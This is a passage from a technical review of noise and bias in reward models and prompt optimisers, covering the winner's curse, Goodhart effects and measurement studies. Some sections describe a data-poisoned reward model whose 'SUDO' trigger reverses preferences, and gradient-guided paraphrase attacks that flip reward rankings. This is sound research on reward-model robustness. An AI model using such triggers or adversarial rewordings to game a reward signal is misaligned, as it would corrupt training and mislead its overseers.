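Two reward models can also give different scores without disagreeing about quality. Bradley–Terry training fits only the differences between scores, so each model can add its own offset to all the scores for a prompt. If one model gives two answers 2.0 and 0.5, and another gives them 7.0 and 5.5, both predict that the first answer will win 82% of the time.

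Raw scores from the two models are therefore not comparable. If a developer takes the lower of the two scores for each answer as a cautious estimate, the first model supplies the score for both answers, and the second has no influence on the choice. The median of three models can fail in the same way, because the model with the middle offset may supply the median every time. An average is safe for choosing between answers to one prompt, since the offsets add the same constant to every answer, but it can mislead if the developer compares scores across prompts.

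Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the offset by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the penalty depends only on their sum. Training can therefore shift both scores until they are centred on zero without changing the gap. In the example, both models would score the answers 0.75 and −0.75. The researchers set the weight $\eta$ to 0.01. If the models are already trained, a developer can subtract each model's average score over the same set of answers to the prompt from its individual scores. Models trained on labels for single outputs, such as "consistent with the article" or "not consistent", don't have this problem because the labels fix the level of the scores.

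Offsets alone could produce a wide spread in raw scores, which makes disagreement harder to measure. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) checked for this in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then attached nine more scoring heads, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads on the same data. When the heads scored preferred answers from four benchmark sets, the variance among the ten scores averaged more than 4 on each set, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the scores for the preferred and rejected answers also varied considerably from head to head. Because offsets cancel out of that gap, this variation means that the heads had learned different preferences.

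Banerjee and colleagues' reward models disagree although they share almost everything. The paper calls them independently trained, but all ten heads use the same frozen representation and differ only in the 2,048 weights that turn it into a score. The experiment therefore excludes the pretraining differences that mattered so much in Eisenstein and colleagues' work. The final training stage lasted only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may be left over from the new heads' random starting weights. Variance also doesn't measure how often the heads would choose different answers, since the gap between two answers' scores can range from 3 to 8 points across heads without changing sign.

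### When rewording reverses a preference

A single reward model can also give conflicting preferences for two wordings of the same comparison. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines preference instability as the reversal of a correct preference after a rewording that keeps the meaning and would not change a person's choice. In one of its examples, a user writes that getting drunk feels good. The better reply suggests deep breathing as another way to relax, while in the worse one the assistant says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking. After both replies were lightly reworded, the reward model preferred the worse one.

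The researchers looked for such reversals in pairs that a model had originally ranked correctly. They used the gradient of the score with respect to each token's internal representation to find the words that most influenced the scores. GPT-4o then reworded each answer at its five most influential positions, with instructions to keep the meaning. The researchers repeated these steps up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the preference reversed. In a simpler test, they added a warning to the better answer, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five such pairs of sentences.

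The table shows the results on pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The reversal rates are shares of the pairs that the model originally ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Correct at first | Reversed by a paraphrase | Reversed by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 41% | 36% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 64% | 38% | 33% |
| Beaver 7B | 53% | 53% | 76% |
| Poisoned-Reward 7B | 74% | 31% | 27% |

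These rates measure how often a deliberate search for a reversal succeeds, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary rewording would reverse a preference. They are more relevant to optimisation, which also tries many wordings and keeps those with high scores. The added sentences are less convincing as changes that preserve meaning, because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it carries a warning. Poisoned-Reward 7B is a special case because its developers corrupted 10% of its training data so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. The word did so for 92.5% of the pairs.

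To repair the models without retraining them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features (here 16,384), only a few of which are active at once. On the harmlessness data, a classifier that compared the features of the two answers could tell reversed paraphrases from the original pairs with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% for a classifier using the raw activity. When Claude wrote the paraphrases for one of the Skywork models instead of GPT-4o, the feature classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so it had partly learned GPT-4o's way of rewording.

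One repair, feature steering, suppresses the 200 features that the altered inputs raised most. Another, residual correction, adds a learned adjustment to the reward model's score without changing the model itself. The adjustment is trained to restore the right order in altered pairs and to stay near zero on unaltered ones. Residual correction worked much better on added sentences than on paraphrases. On the harmlessness data, it restored between 81% and 100% of the preferences that added sentences had reversed. For the Skywork Llama model, it restored only 20.5% of the preferences that paraphrases had reversed, while steering restored 29.5%.

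The repairs also reversed some preferences that had been correct. Residual correction reversed 6.2% of the Skywork Llama model's correct preferences on the unaltered versions of the paraphrased pairs. On these figures, it would do more good than harm only if at least 23% of such pairs were in their reversed form. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at about 87%. Steering did more damage, reversing 14.2% of the correct preferences and lowering the benchmark accuracy to 81.4%. It lowered the Skywork Qwen model's benchmark accuracy from 83.0% to 59.6%.

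A control experiment gives another reason to doubt that steering can correct preferences reversed by paraphrases. In Poisoned-Reward 7B, suppressing the selected features restored 35.4% of these preferences, and suppressing 200 features chosen at random restored 34.8%. For preferences reversed by trigger words, the figures were 95.1% and 14.1%. The method can locate a specific trigger, but it has not found the features that make a reward model sensitive to ordinary wording.

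### How a near-tie can change the policy

Whether a small difference between reward models matters depends on how strongly training responds to it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses this mathematically. If every reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the best achievable total reward from any action changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of the best action therefore changes smoothly, but which action is best can change abruptly. If two actions tie for best, even a tiny bonus to one makes it the only best action, and a policy that always takes the best action may switch completely. If one action leads by a clear margin, a small enough change in reward does not change the choice.

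The switch barely changes the proxy score, since the two outputs had nearly equal scores, but it does harm when the outputs differ in true quality. For example, a reward for correct final answers gives the same score to a correct response whether or not it follows the user's instructions. Xu cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning for reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of responses that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.

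In practice, the KL penalty softens the switch. From the exact solution given earlier, the odds between two outputs are

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either output, only the exponential remains. Suppose one reward model puts the first output ahead by 0.01, and a retrained model puts it behind by 0.01. The effect on the policy depends on $\beta$:

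| $\beta$ | Odds at +0.01 | Odds at −0.01 | Share of the first output, out of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7.4 : 1 | 1 : 7.4 | falls from 88% to 12% |
| 0.02 | 1.6 : 1 | 1 : 1.6 | falls from 62% to 38% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 : 1 | 1 : 1.1 | falls from 52% to 48% |

Whether a reward difference is small or large therefore depends on $\beta$. The reference policy matters too. If it produces the first output 20 times as often as the second, then at $\beta = 0.005$ the odds fall from 148:1 to 2.7:1, and the first output is still more common. A complete reversal requires two outputs with nearly equal rewards that the reference policy produces about equally often, a weak penalty, and enough training to approach the optimum.

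Xu proves a general limit on such changes for policies trained with an entropy bonus, a term of weight $\alpha$ that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. When no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability of any action changes by at most $\varepsilon / \big(2\alpha(1-\gamma)\big)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A KL penalty of the same weight has the same effect when the reference policy gives all outputs equal probability. In the example, each of the two rewards could have changed by 0.01, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the policy makes a single choice between whole outputs, so that $\gamma = 0$, the limit at a weight of 0.1 is 5 percentage points, almost exactly the change in the table. At a weight of 0.005, the limit is 100 points, which rules out no change at all. For text generated token by token, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 makes the limit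 100 times larger. A larger weight makes the policy more stable but leaves more probability on outputs with lower rewards.

Developers can also break ties on purpose. Xu describes a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the reasoning misses a requested length. Missing the target by 100 tokens lowers the score by only 0.03, so the penalty mainly affects how equally correct responses rank against each other. The trained models learned to stay close to the requested length.

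Xu trained versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Two of the versions had the same data and mixture of prompts and differed only in what Xu calls a slight modification to the safety reward model, but their results differed widely across safety and human-values benchmarks. For a third version, Xu kept the original reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Its results also differed substantially from the first version's.

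The experiment shows that the whole training process is sensitive, but it does not isolate near-ties as the cause. Xu does not say how much the modification changed the scores, so readers can't judge whether the change was small relative to the penalty. Xu also did not repeat any runs with identical settings, and acknowledges that random sampling during training can make runs differ. The missing repeats matter more because the third version changed a good deal with no change to the reward models. A stronger test would train several policies with each reward model, changing only the random seed, to see whether policies differ more between reward models than between seeds. It would also measure whether behaviour changed most on prompts where the original reward model had scored competing outputs almost equally.

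## Why the best measured score is too high

An unbiased score is right on average for a candidate chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because its score was the highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the resulting bias its name. It is also called the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, treats the auction and the choice of a best-scoring item as two forms of the same selection rule.

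### From unbiased scores to a biased winner

Suppose candidate $k$ has true quality $q_k$ and measured score $m_k$, and the error in each score averages zero. Let $j$ be the candidate that is truly best and $w$ the one with the highest measured score. By definition $m_w$ is at least as high as $m_j$, so averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[m_w] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[m_j] \;=\; q_j \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[q_w]$$

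The last step holds because no candidate is truly better than $j$. On average, the winner's score is therefore at least as high as its true quality, and strictly higher if noise can put another candidate's score above $j$'s. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages.

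Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with three options that are all worth zero. If each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three is 0.85 too high on average. The bias shrinks when the options differ in true value. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued for an error in their simulation. The original article put the biases in the last two cases at 0.22 and 0.05.

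Overstatement, $m_w - q_w$, is different from regret, $q_j - q_w$, which is the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate. With three worthless options, the overstatement averages 0.85 but the regret is zero. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best statistical correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about.

Estimates of regret can suffer from the winner's curse too. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) checked whether a prompt optimiser had found better prompts than the ones it returned. The best prompt from each run seemed to beat the returned one by 0.021 on average on the test data, but it had been picked for having the highest of 5 to 17 noisy scores on that same data. When the researchers instead picked the best prompt on one half of the test data and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the advantage was −0.001.

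### How much of the lead is real

Hu and Tang work out the size of the bias for one round of a prompt-improvement loop. A language model proposes $K$ rewrites of the current prompt, which they call the incumbent. The loop scores the rewrites and the incumbent on the same $n$ fresh items, meaning items that no earlier decision has used. The measured gain of rewrite $k$ over the incumbent is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k$$

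The true gain $\Delta_k$ varies between rewrites with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each rewrite's own measurement error, $\eta_k$, has standard deviation $e$. All the rewrites also share the error $c$, because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. For example, if the incumbent happens to do badly on these items, every rewrite looks better than it is. The shared error can't change which rewrite scores highest, and it averages zero on fresh items.

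The model assumes that all these quantities are independent and normally distributed. The share of the variation between the rewrites' scores that reflects real differences is the reliability:

$$h = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

A rewrite that scores 10 points above the average rewrite is then, on average, $10h$ points better. The highest of $K$ scores lies $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$ above the average rewrite, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen). A fraction $h$ of that lead is real, so the expected overstatement is

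$$(1-h)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K$$

Animal breeders use the same relationship to predict how much of the advantage of selected parents will appear in their offspring.

Suppose a loop compares four rewrites whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the candidate-specific noise has a variance of 0.05 per item. With right-or-wrong grading, two rewrites then get different results on about one item in ten. Averaging over $n$ items gives $e = \sqrt{0.05/n}$, or 5.6 points for 16 items. The table shows leads over the average of the four rewrites, in points.

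| Items | Noise $e$ | Reliability $h$ | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.11 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The smallest set produces the largest measured lead and the smallest real lead, so a developer who compared these runs by measured lead would choose the worst one. Variation between repeated judge calls on the same item adds to $e$ and increases the overstatement. If those calls had a standard deviation of 10 points, the overstatement with 16 items would rise from 5.4 to 6.0 points.

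Testing more rewrites also raises the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite faster than its true lead. Scoring 16 rewrites on 16 items each takes 256 scores, the same as scoring four rewrites on 64 items each. In this example, the winner's true lead is 1.2 points in both designs, but its measured lead is 10.5 points with 16 rewrites and 3.5 points with four.

Multiplying each measured lead by $h$ removes the bias on average, and Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustments of this sort. If all the candidates' scores are equally noisy, the adjustment keeps their order, so the same candidate is chosen and only its reported score is corrected. The adjustment can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. In the example, a lead of 8 points on 16 items shrinks to 0.9, while a lead of 4 points on 256 items shrinks to 2.7.

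### Accepting only changes that look better

The formula describes the best-scoring rewrite whether or not the loop adopts it. A greedy loop adopts that rewrite only if its measured gain over the current version is positive. This filter adds to the bias when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful rewrite, unlike a helpful one, can pass only if the error in its measured gain is larger than the harm.

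Hu and Tang consider a rewrite that is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, $e$. Its measurement error averages zero, but the loop accepts it only when the error exceeds $+e$. This happens about 16% of the time, and errors that large average $1.53e$. If $e$ is 5.6 points, the rewrite appears to gain 2.9 points when accepted but actually loses 5.6. A rewrite that is better than the incumbent by $e$ is accepted 84% of the time, and its error then averages only $0.29e$. In Hu and Tang's runs, most rewrites after the first made the prompt worse.

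A better rule would accept a rewrite only if its expected true gain, given its measured gain, is positive. Without a shared error, that expectation is $\mu + h(\hat\Delta - \mu)$, which is positive when

$$\hat\Delta \;>\; -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

The required gain is the average harm of a proposal times the ratio of noise variance to the variance of true effects. If the average rewrite in the example loses 2 points, the required gain is 15.6 points with 16 items and 1.0 point with 256. Both equal 2.5 items, so with right-or-wrong grading the rewrite needs at least three more correct answers than the incumbent.

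A conventional significance test does not account for how often proposals help. At the 5% level it requires a gain of about $1.64e$, which is 9.2 points with 16 items and 2.3 with 256. For these proposals, the test is too lenient on the small set and too strict on the large one. Greedy acceptance, which has a threshold of zero, is best only when proposals are neutral on average. If they help on average, the Bayes threshold is negative, and the loop should adopt some rewrites that score slightly below the incumbent.

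A shared error calls for more caution when all the rewrites seem to improve at once, because the likeliest reason is that the incumbent had bad luck with the items. If $e_c$ is the standard deviation of the shared error, the full rule still multiplies a rewrite's lead over the group by $h$, but it multiplies the difference between the group's average gain and $\mu$ by only

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2+K e_c^2}$$

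With four rewrites, 16 items and a shared error as large as the candidate-specific one, that factor is 0.025, compared with 0.11 for $h$.

To use this rule, developers have to estimate $\mu$ and $s$, which may require a separate pilot run with many items. The rule also maximises only the expected gain of the current round and does not account for how a change affects later proposals.

### How quality can fall while every change reports a gain

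Acceptance errors can accumulate over a run. Hu and Tang analyse an extreme case in which every rewrite is equally harmful, so that $s = 0$ and $\mu < 0$, and the loop draws fresh items each round. Selection then has no real differences to find. A greedy loop accepts a rewrite whenever luck outweighs the harm, which happens with probability

$$p = \Pr\Big[\,c + e\max_{k\le K} Z_k > |\mu|\,\Big]$$

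where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal draws. True quality falls by $|\mu|\,p$ per round on average, yet every accepted change has a positive measured gain.

Suppose each rewrite lowers true quality by 2 points, the loop tests four rewrites per round on 16 items, and the noise is as in the earlier example with no shared error. The loop accepts a change in 83% of rounds, and an accepted change appears to gain 4.9 points on average. After ten rounds, the reported gains add up to about 40 points, while true quality has fallen by about 17. With 256 items, the loop accepts a change in 27% of rounds and loses about 5 points over ten rounds. Testing more rewrites per round increases the loss, because the largest upward error among them tends to be larger. A developer could still detect the decline from the incumbent's scores, since each round measures it on items that were not used to select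 it.

Hu and Tang identify this as regressional Goodhart, a category from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest are usually less exceptional at basketball than in height.

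In a single choice, noise of this kind weakens selection but does not reverse it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same reliability ratio, $h$, for a reward model whose score is true quality plus independent normal noise. Each extra point of proxy score predicts an extra $h$ points of quality, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of four harmful rewrites is therefore no worse on average than choosing one at random. Hu and Tang's loop loses quality because it replaces an incumbent that was better than all the proposals.

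The prediction that quality keeps rising also depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies policies that trade a proxy score against KL divergence from a starting policy. If the errors are independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme errors are very rare), optimisation improves true quality, potentially without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy scores with almost no improvement in true quality, because extreme scores come mainly from extreme errors.

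### When the loop reuses its items

The error in a measured gain is the new candidate's error minus the incumbent's. The incumbent's error averages zero on fresh items, but it tends to be positive when a run uses the same selection set throughout, because luck on those items helped the incumbent win.

Suppose the incumbent prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 76% on the selection set by luck. If a new prompt has a true accuracy of 73% and scores 73%, the loop rejects it even though it is more accurate. Later candidates must also beat 76% to replace the incumbent. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

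How hard it is for a new candidate to beat the incumbent depends on how much of the incumbent's luck it inherits. A rewritten prompt may answer many items just as the incumbent does, including some that the incumbent got right by chance. If the new prompt kept four of the six lucky points, it would score 77% and pass. Hu and Tang's equations don't determine how much luck candidates inherit. In their experiments, when changes were accepted against a previously selected incumbent, the measured gains were inflated by less than the fresh-item model implied. This is consistent with lock-in but doesn't show that lock-in was the cause.

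Lock-in can help when most proposals are harmful, because it makes a greedy loop more conservative. But the loop may keep an incumbent that scored well by luck and reject small improvements. Reusing a fixed set with stored scores also limits the total gain a loop can report, because the accepted gains add up to the final score minus the starting score. A loop that starts at 70% can report at most 30 points. If every round uses new items, the sum of the reported gains has no such limit.

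If a judge does the scoring, the incumbent's stored score includes luck from both the original judge call and the choice of items. Calling the judge again each round replaces the old call's error with a new one that averages zero, but the luck from the choice of items remains until the loop changes the items.

Hu and Tang derive the overstatement formula, the Bayes threshold and the steady loss of quality for fresh items only. On a reused set, these results apply to the first round but not to a first acceptance that follows several rejections, because those rejections are evidence that the starting prompt was lucky on those items. The results also fail if the model that rewrites the prompts sees the incumbent's mistakes on the selection items, since it can then tailor new prompts to them. For both fresh and reused items, the error in a measured gain equals the candidate's error minus the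 incumbent's. On a reused set with stored scores, each accepted change therefore raises the gap between the incumbent's selection score and its true accuracy by the amount that the measured gain overstates the real one.

### Luck and flaws in the evaluator

When a single choice is made among fixed outputs, random errors that vary between calls and consistent evaluator errors contribute to the overstatement in the same way. Arbuzov writes the overstatement as $\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}$ times the expected maximum, where $\lambda$ is the reliability and $V$ is the variance of the total error, including both kinds. With $V = e^2$ and $\lambda = h$, this equals Hu and Tang's formula. Best-of-n is therefore subject to the winner's curse even if a scalar reward model gives an output the same score on every call, because the model's errors still differ between outputs.

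Testing the winner on new items and calls corrects for luck with the original ones, but not for a consistent flaw in the scoring. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how such a flaw can defeat a common safeguard in management research, where one predictive model chooses a policy and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it. The safeguard works if the models' errors are purely random. It fails if both models err in the same direction, as they can when their mathematical form is too simple or when regularisation pulls their predictions towards zero where data are scarce. In the paper's simulation of assigning refugees to cities, standard model-based evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%, even though the data were constructed so that no assignment policy could beat chance.

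A search can also exploit a consistent flaw repeatedly, which it can't do with luck. If a judge overrates a confident tone, the next rewrite can make the answers even more confident and raise the score again. Continued optimisation may then reach outputs for which the score no longer tracks quality as it did before, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes most of the eventual fall in quality in its experiments to this mechanism, because independent normal noise alone can't produce such a fall.

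Checking a winner on new items, first with the same judge and then with human raters, can separate lucky selection from a flaw in the judge. Suppose a prompt leads the incumbent by 6 points on the selection set. On a large set of new items, it leads by 4 points according to the same judge and by 1 point according to careful human raters. About 2 points of the original lead were luck, and another 3 came from something in the new prompt's answers that the judge consistently overrates.

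## What scoring noise does to prompt optimisation

The formulas for the winner's curse assume fresh items and normally distributed effects, but prompt optimisers usually reuse one small set of items, and the quality of their rewrites is not normally distributed. Hu and Tang tested the theory by scoring prompts twice, once on the items the optimisation loop used to select them and once on 600 held-out items.

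In most runs, a small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters both did the task and rewrote its own instruction. Every run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." Each round, the model received the current instruction and four of its own mistakes, and wrote four rewrites. The loop scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same for all 20 rounds, and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The three tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they ask for), Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A program compared each answer with the correct one, so these runs involved no judge.

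### Most rewrites made the prompt worse

In some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite, including those the loop rejected, on the held-out items. These "oracle" runs show the real effects of the proposals, which are normally unavailable to a loop.

On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites beat the original one-sentence instruction, but on Banking77, at most a quarter of the Qwen2.5 models' first rewrites did. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Rewrites by stronger models were not much better. When Qwen2.5-14B rewrote TREC instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 9% of its later rewrites helped.

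To measure the winner's curse, the researchers split the held-out items, chose each round's best rewrite on one part and scored it on the other. With 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over the average rewrite remained on the second part, depending on the setting. The formula's prediction of this share was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. The error fell to 3.4 points when they replaced the normal distribution with the observed one, which accounts for the few catastrophic rewrites. This tests only the formula's form, because its inputs came from the same runs.

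A harder test used estimates from these pilot runs to predict new ones. Across 72 changes that loops accepted in their first round, measured gains exceeded held-out gains by 9.1 points with 16 items, against the model's prediction of 9.0. The gap was 3.2 points with 64 items (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 points with 256 items (predicted 1.3). Predictions were less accurate in some individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the gap was 12.9 points against a prediction of 7.0, though that figure comes from only four accepted changes.

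The loop compares later changes with an incumbent it has already chosen on the same items. Scoring on 16 items overstated these changes by an average of 5.2 points, about half the overstatement the model predicts for fresh items. This fits the lock-in mechanism described earlier, in which the incumbent's lucky score makes it hard to beat.

Lock-in may even have protected these loops from bad proposals. In one exploratory comparison on TREC, loops that drew 64 new items every round accepted 33 changes over three runs, while loops that reused their items accepted 16. The loops with new items accepted a larger share of harmful changes (39% against 25%) and gained less (14.4 points against 21.3). Three runs per condition are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with new items also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from.

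### What the loops reported and what they gained

The exploratory runs were flawed because the model saw mistakes from the selection set, so a larger set gave it more information as well as better measurements. Hu and Tang therefore wrote down five hypotheses and ran a second study, with eight random seeds per condition, new held-out items and a separate pool of items to supply the mistakes. The table shows the results for greedy loops, in percentage points.

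| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The hypothesis about the loops' own scores had the strongest support. Final selection scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

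A larger selection set led to better prompts on TREC but not on GSM8K. On TREC, the advantage came from accepting more changes rather than from filtering out harmful ones. With the smaller model, loops with 256 items accepted 46 changes, of which 8 were harmful, while loops with 16 items accepted 22, of which 4 were harmful, nearly the same share. The 16-item loops probably accepted fewer changes because their scores move in steps of 6 points, so many real improvements of 2 or 3 points look like ties or losses. The larger set also requires 16 times as many evaluations.

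Another hypothesis was that greedy loops with 16 items would make Banking77 prompts worse, as they had in the exploratory runs, where accuracy fell by 5.4 points. In the new runs, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, and half of the seeds showed no loss. These loops reused their items, and they did not show the steady decline that theory predicts for harmful proposals and fresh items. The selection scores were still badly misleading, rising by 12.5 points while true accuracy barely changed. The remaining two hypotheses, about stricter rules for accepting a change, also failed.

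Few developers start from a one-sentence instruction, so Hu and Tang also ran the loop from a competent one, using the newer Qwen3.5-4B. With the one-sentence start, this model's first round had supplied nearly all of the final gain. With the competent start and 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of the eight seeds after seeing the first results, so the significance tests on this comparison are exploratory.

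### GEPA and MIPROv2

The same problem affects two widely used optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and Qwen3.8-27B writing the instructions, and compared validation scores with accuracy on the 600 held-out items. The GEPA runs in the table had a budget of 1,000 metric calls, each scoring one answer. All gains are in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

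| Optimiser and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These results concern the validation scores that the optimisers use to select prompts. They don't cast doubt on the gains that GEPA's developers published, which were measured on separate test sets.

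With 16 validation items, GEPA reported twice its real gain on TREC, but it found prompts as good as those it found with 256. One reason is that GEPA uses most of its budget to score candidates. Scoring on 16 items takes fewer calls, so those runs could request about ten times as many rewrites from the writing model. With a budget of 2,250 calls, the 16-item runs collected 91 candidates on average and the 256-item runs only nine, and their held-out gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points. Another reason may be that most of the gain came from the early rewrites. At 1,000 calls, the 256-item runs had found only three candidates but had already gained 18.9 points.

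GEPA had little left to gain when it started from a program it had already optimised. With 16 validation items, it still reported an improvement of 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. The formula treats the candidates as a random sample, but GEPA uses the same validation scores to choose which prompts to develop further.

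For MIPROv2, a larger set produced better prompts on TREC in all five seeds. MIPROv2 writes its instructions before the search, so both set sizes had nearly the same candidates, and the small set did not have the advantage of finding more. In three of the ten runs with the small 16-item set, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the unimproved starting program.

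The size of the overstatement is therefore a poor predictor of how much worse the final prompt will be. GEPA's validation score on TREC overstated its gain by almost 20 points, but the final prompt was no worse as a result. MIPROv2's validation score overstated its gain by 5.5 points, and its prompts gained only half as much as those it found with the larger set.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

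If greedy loops accept many harmful changes by luck, a stricter rule might help. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with four alternatives.

A McNemar test uses only the items where the two prompts get different results and checks whether chance could explain the rewrite's lead on them. With 16 items and a 5% significance level, the smallest significant lead is five wins and no losses, a measured gain of 31 points.

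PACE, which Shawn proposed in 2026 after counting the harmful edits that greedy loops accepted, treats each such item as a bet on the rewrite. The test starts with one unit of wealth and stakes half of what it has on each bet. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the test accepts the rewrite when the wealth reaches 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so on a 16-item set the rewrite must lead by at least 50 percentage points. Betting lets the test stop at any item without raising its error rate.

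Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on one half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The Bayes gate uses the rule derived in the previous section, accepting a rewrite only if its expected true gain is positive. It estimates the average harm and the spread of proposals from a pilot run with many items.

Hu and Tang first tested the rules on isolated decisions, drawing fresh items for each one, and then ran most of the rules in complete loops. The table gives results for 16 items, in points of held-out accuracy. The whole-run column averages four combinations of model and task.

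| Rule | Average effect of one isolated decision | Final gain compared with greedy over whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | – |
| McNemar test at 5% | +0.06 | about −5 |
| PACE | +0.02 | not tested |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | −1.6 |
| Bayes gate | +0.28 | −2.1 |

In isolated decisions, greedy acceptance caused an average loss, which every alternative avoided, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. The greedy rule accepted a rewrite in 44% of decisions and the Bayes gate in 8%. But 58% of the rewrites the greedy rule accepted were harmful, compared with 59% for the gate, so the gate was no better at telling good rewrites from bad ones. When most proposals are harmful, rejecting nearly all of them is enough to do better than greedy acceptance. With 128 items per decision, the gate's advantage over greedy acceptance shrank from 0.77 points to 0.08.

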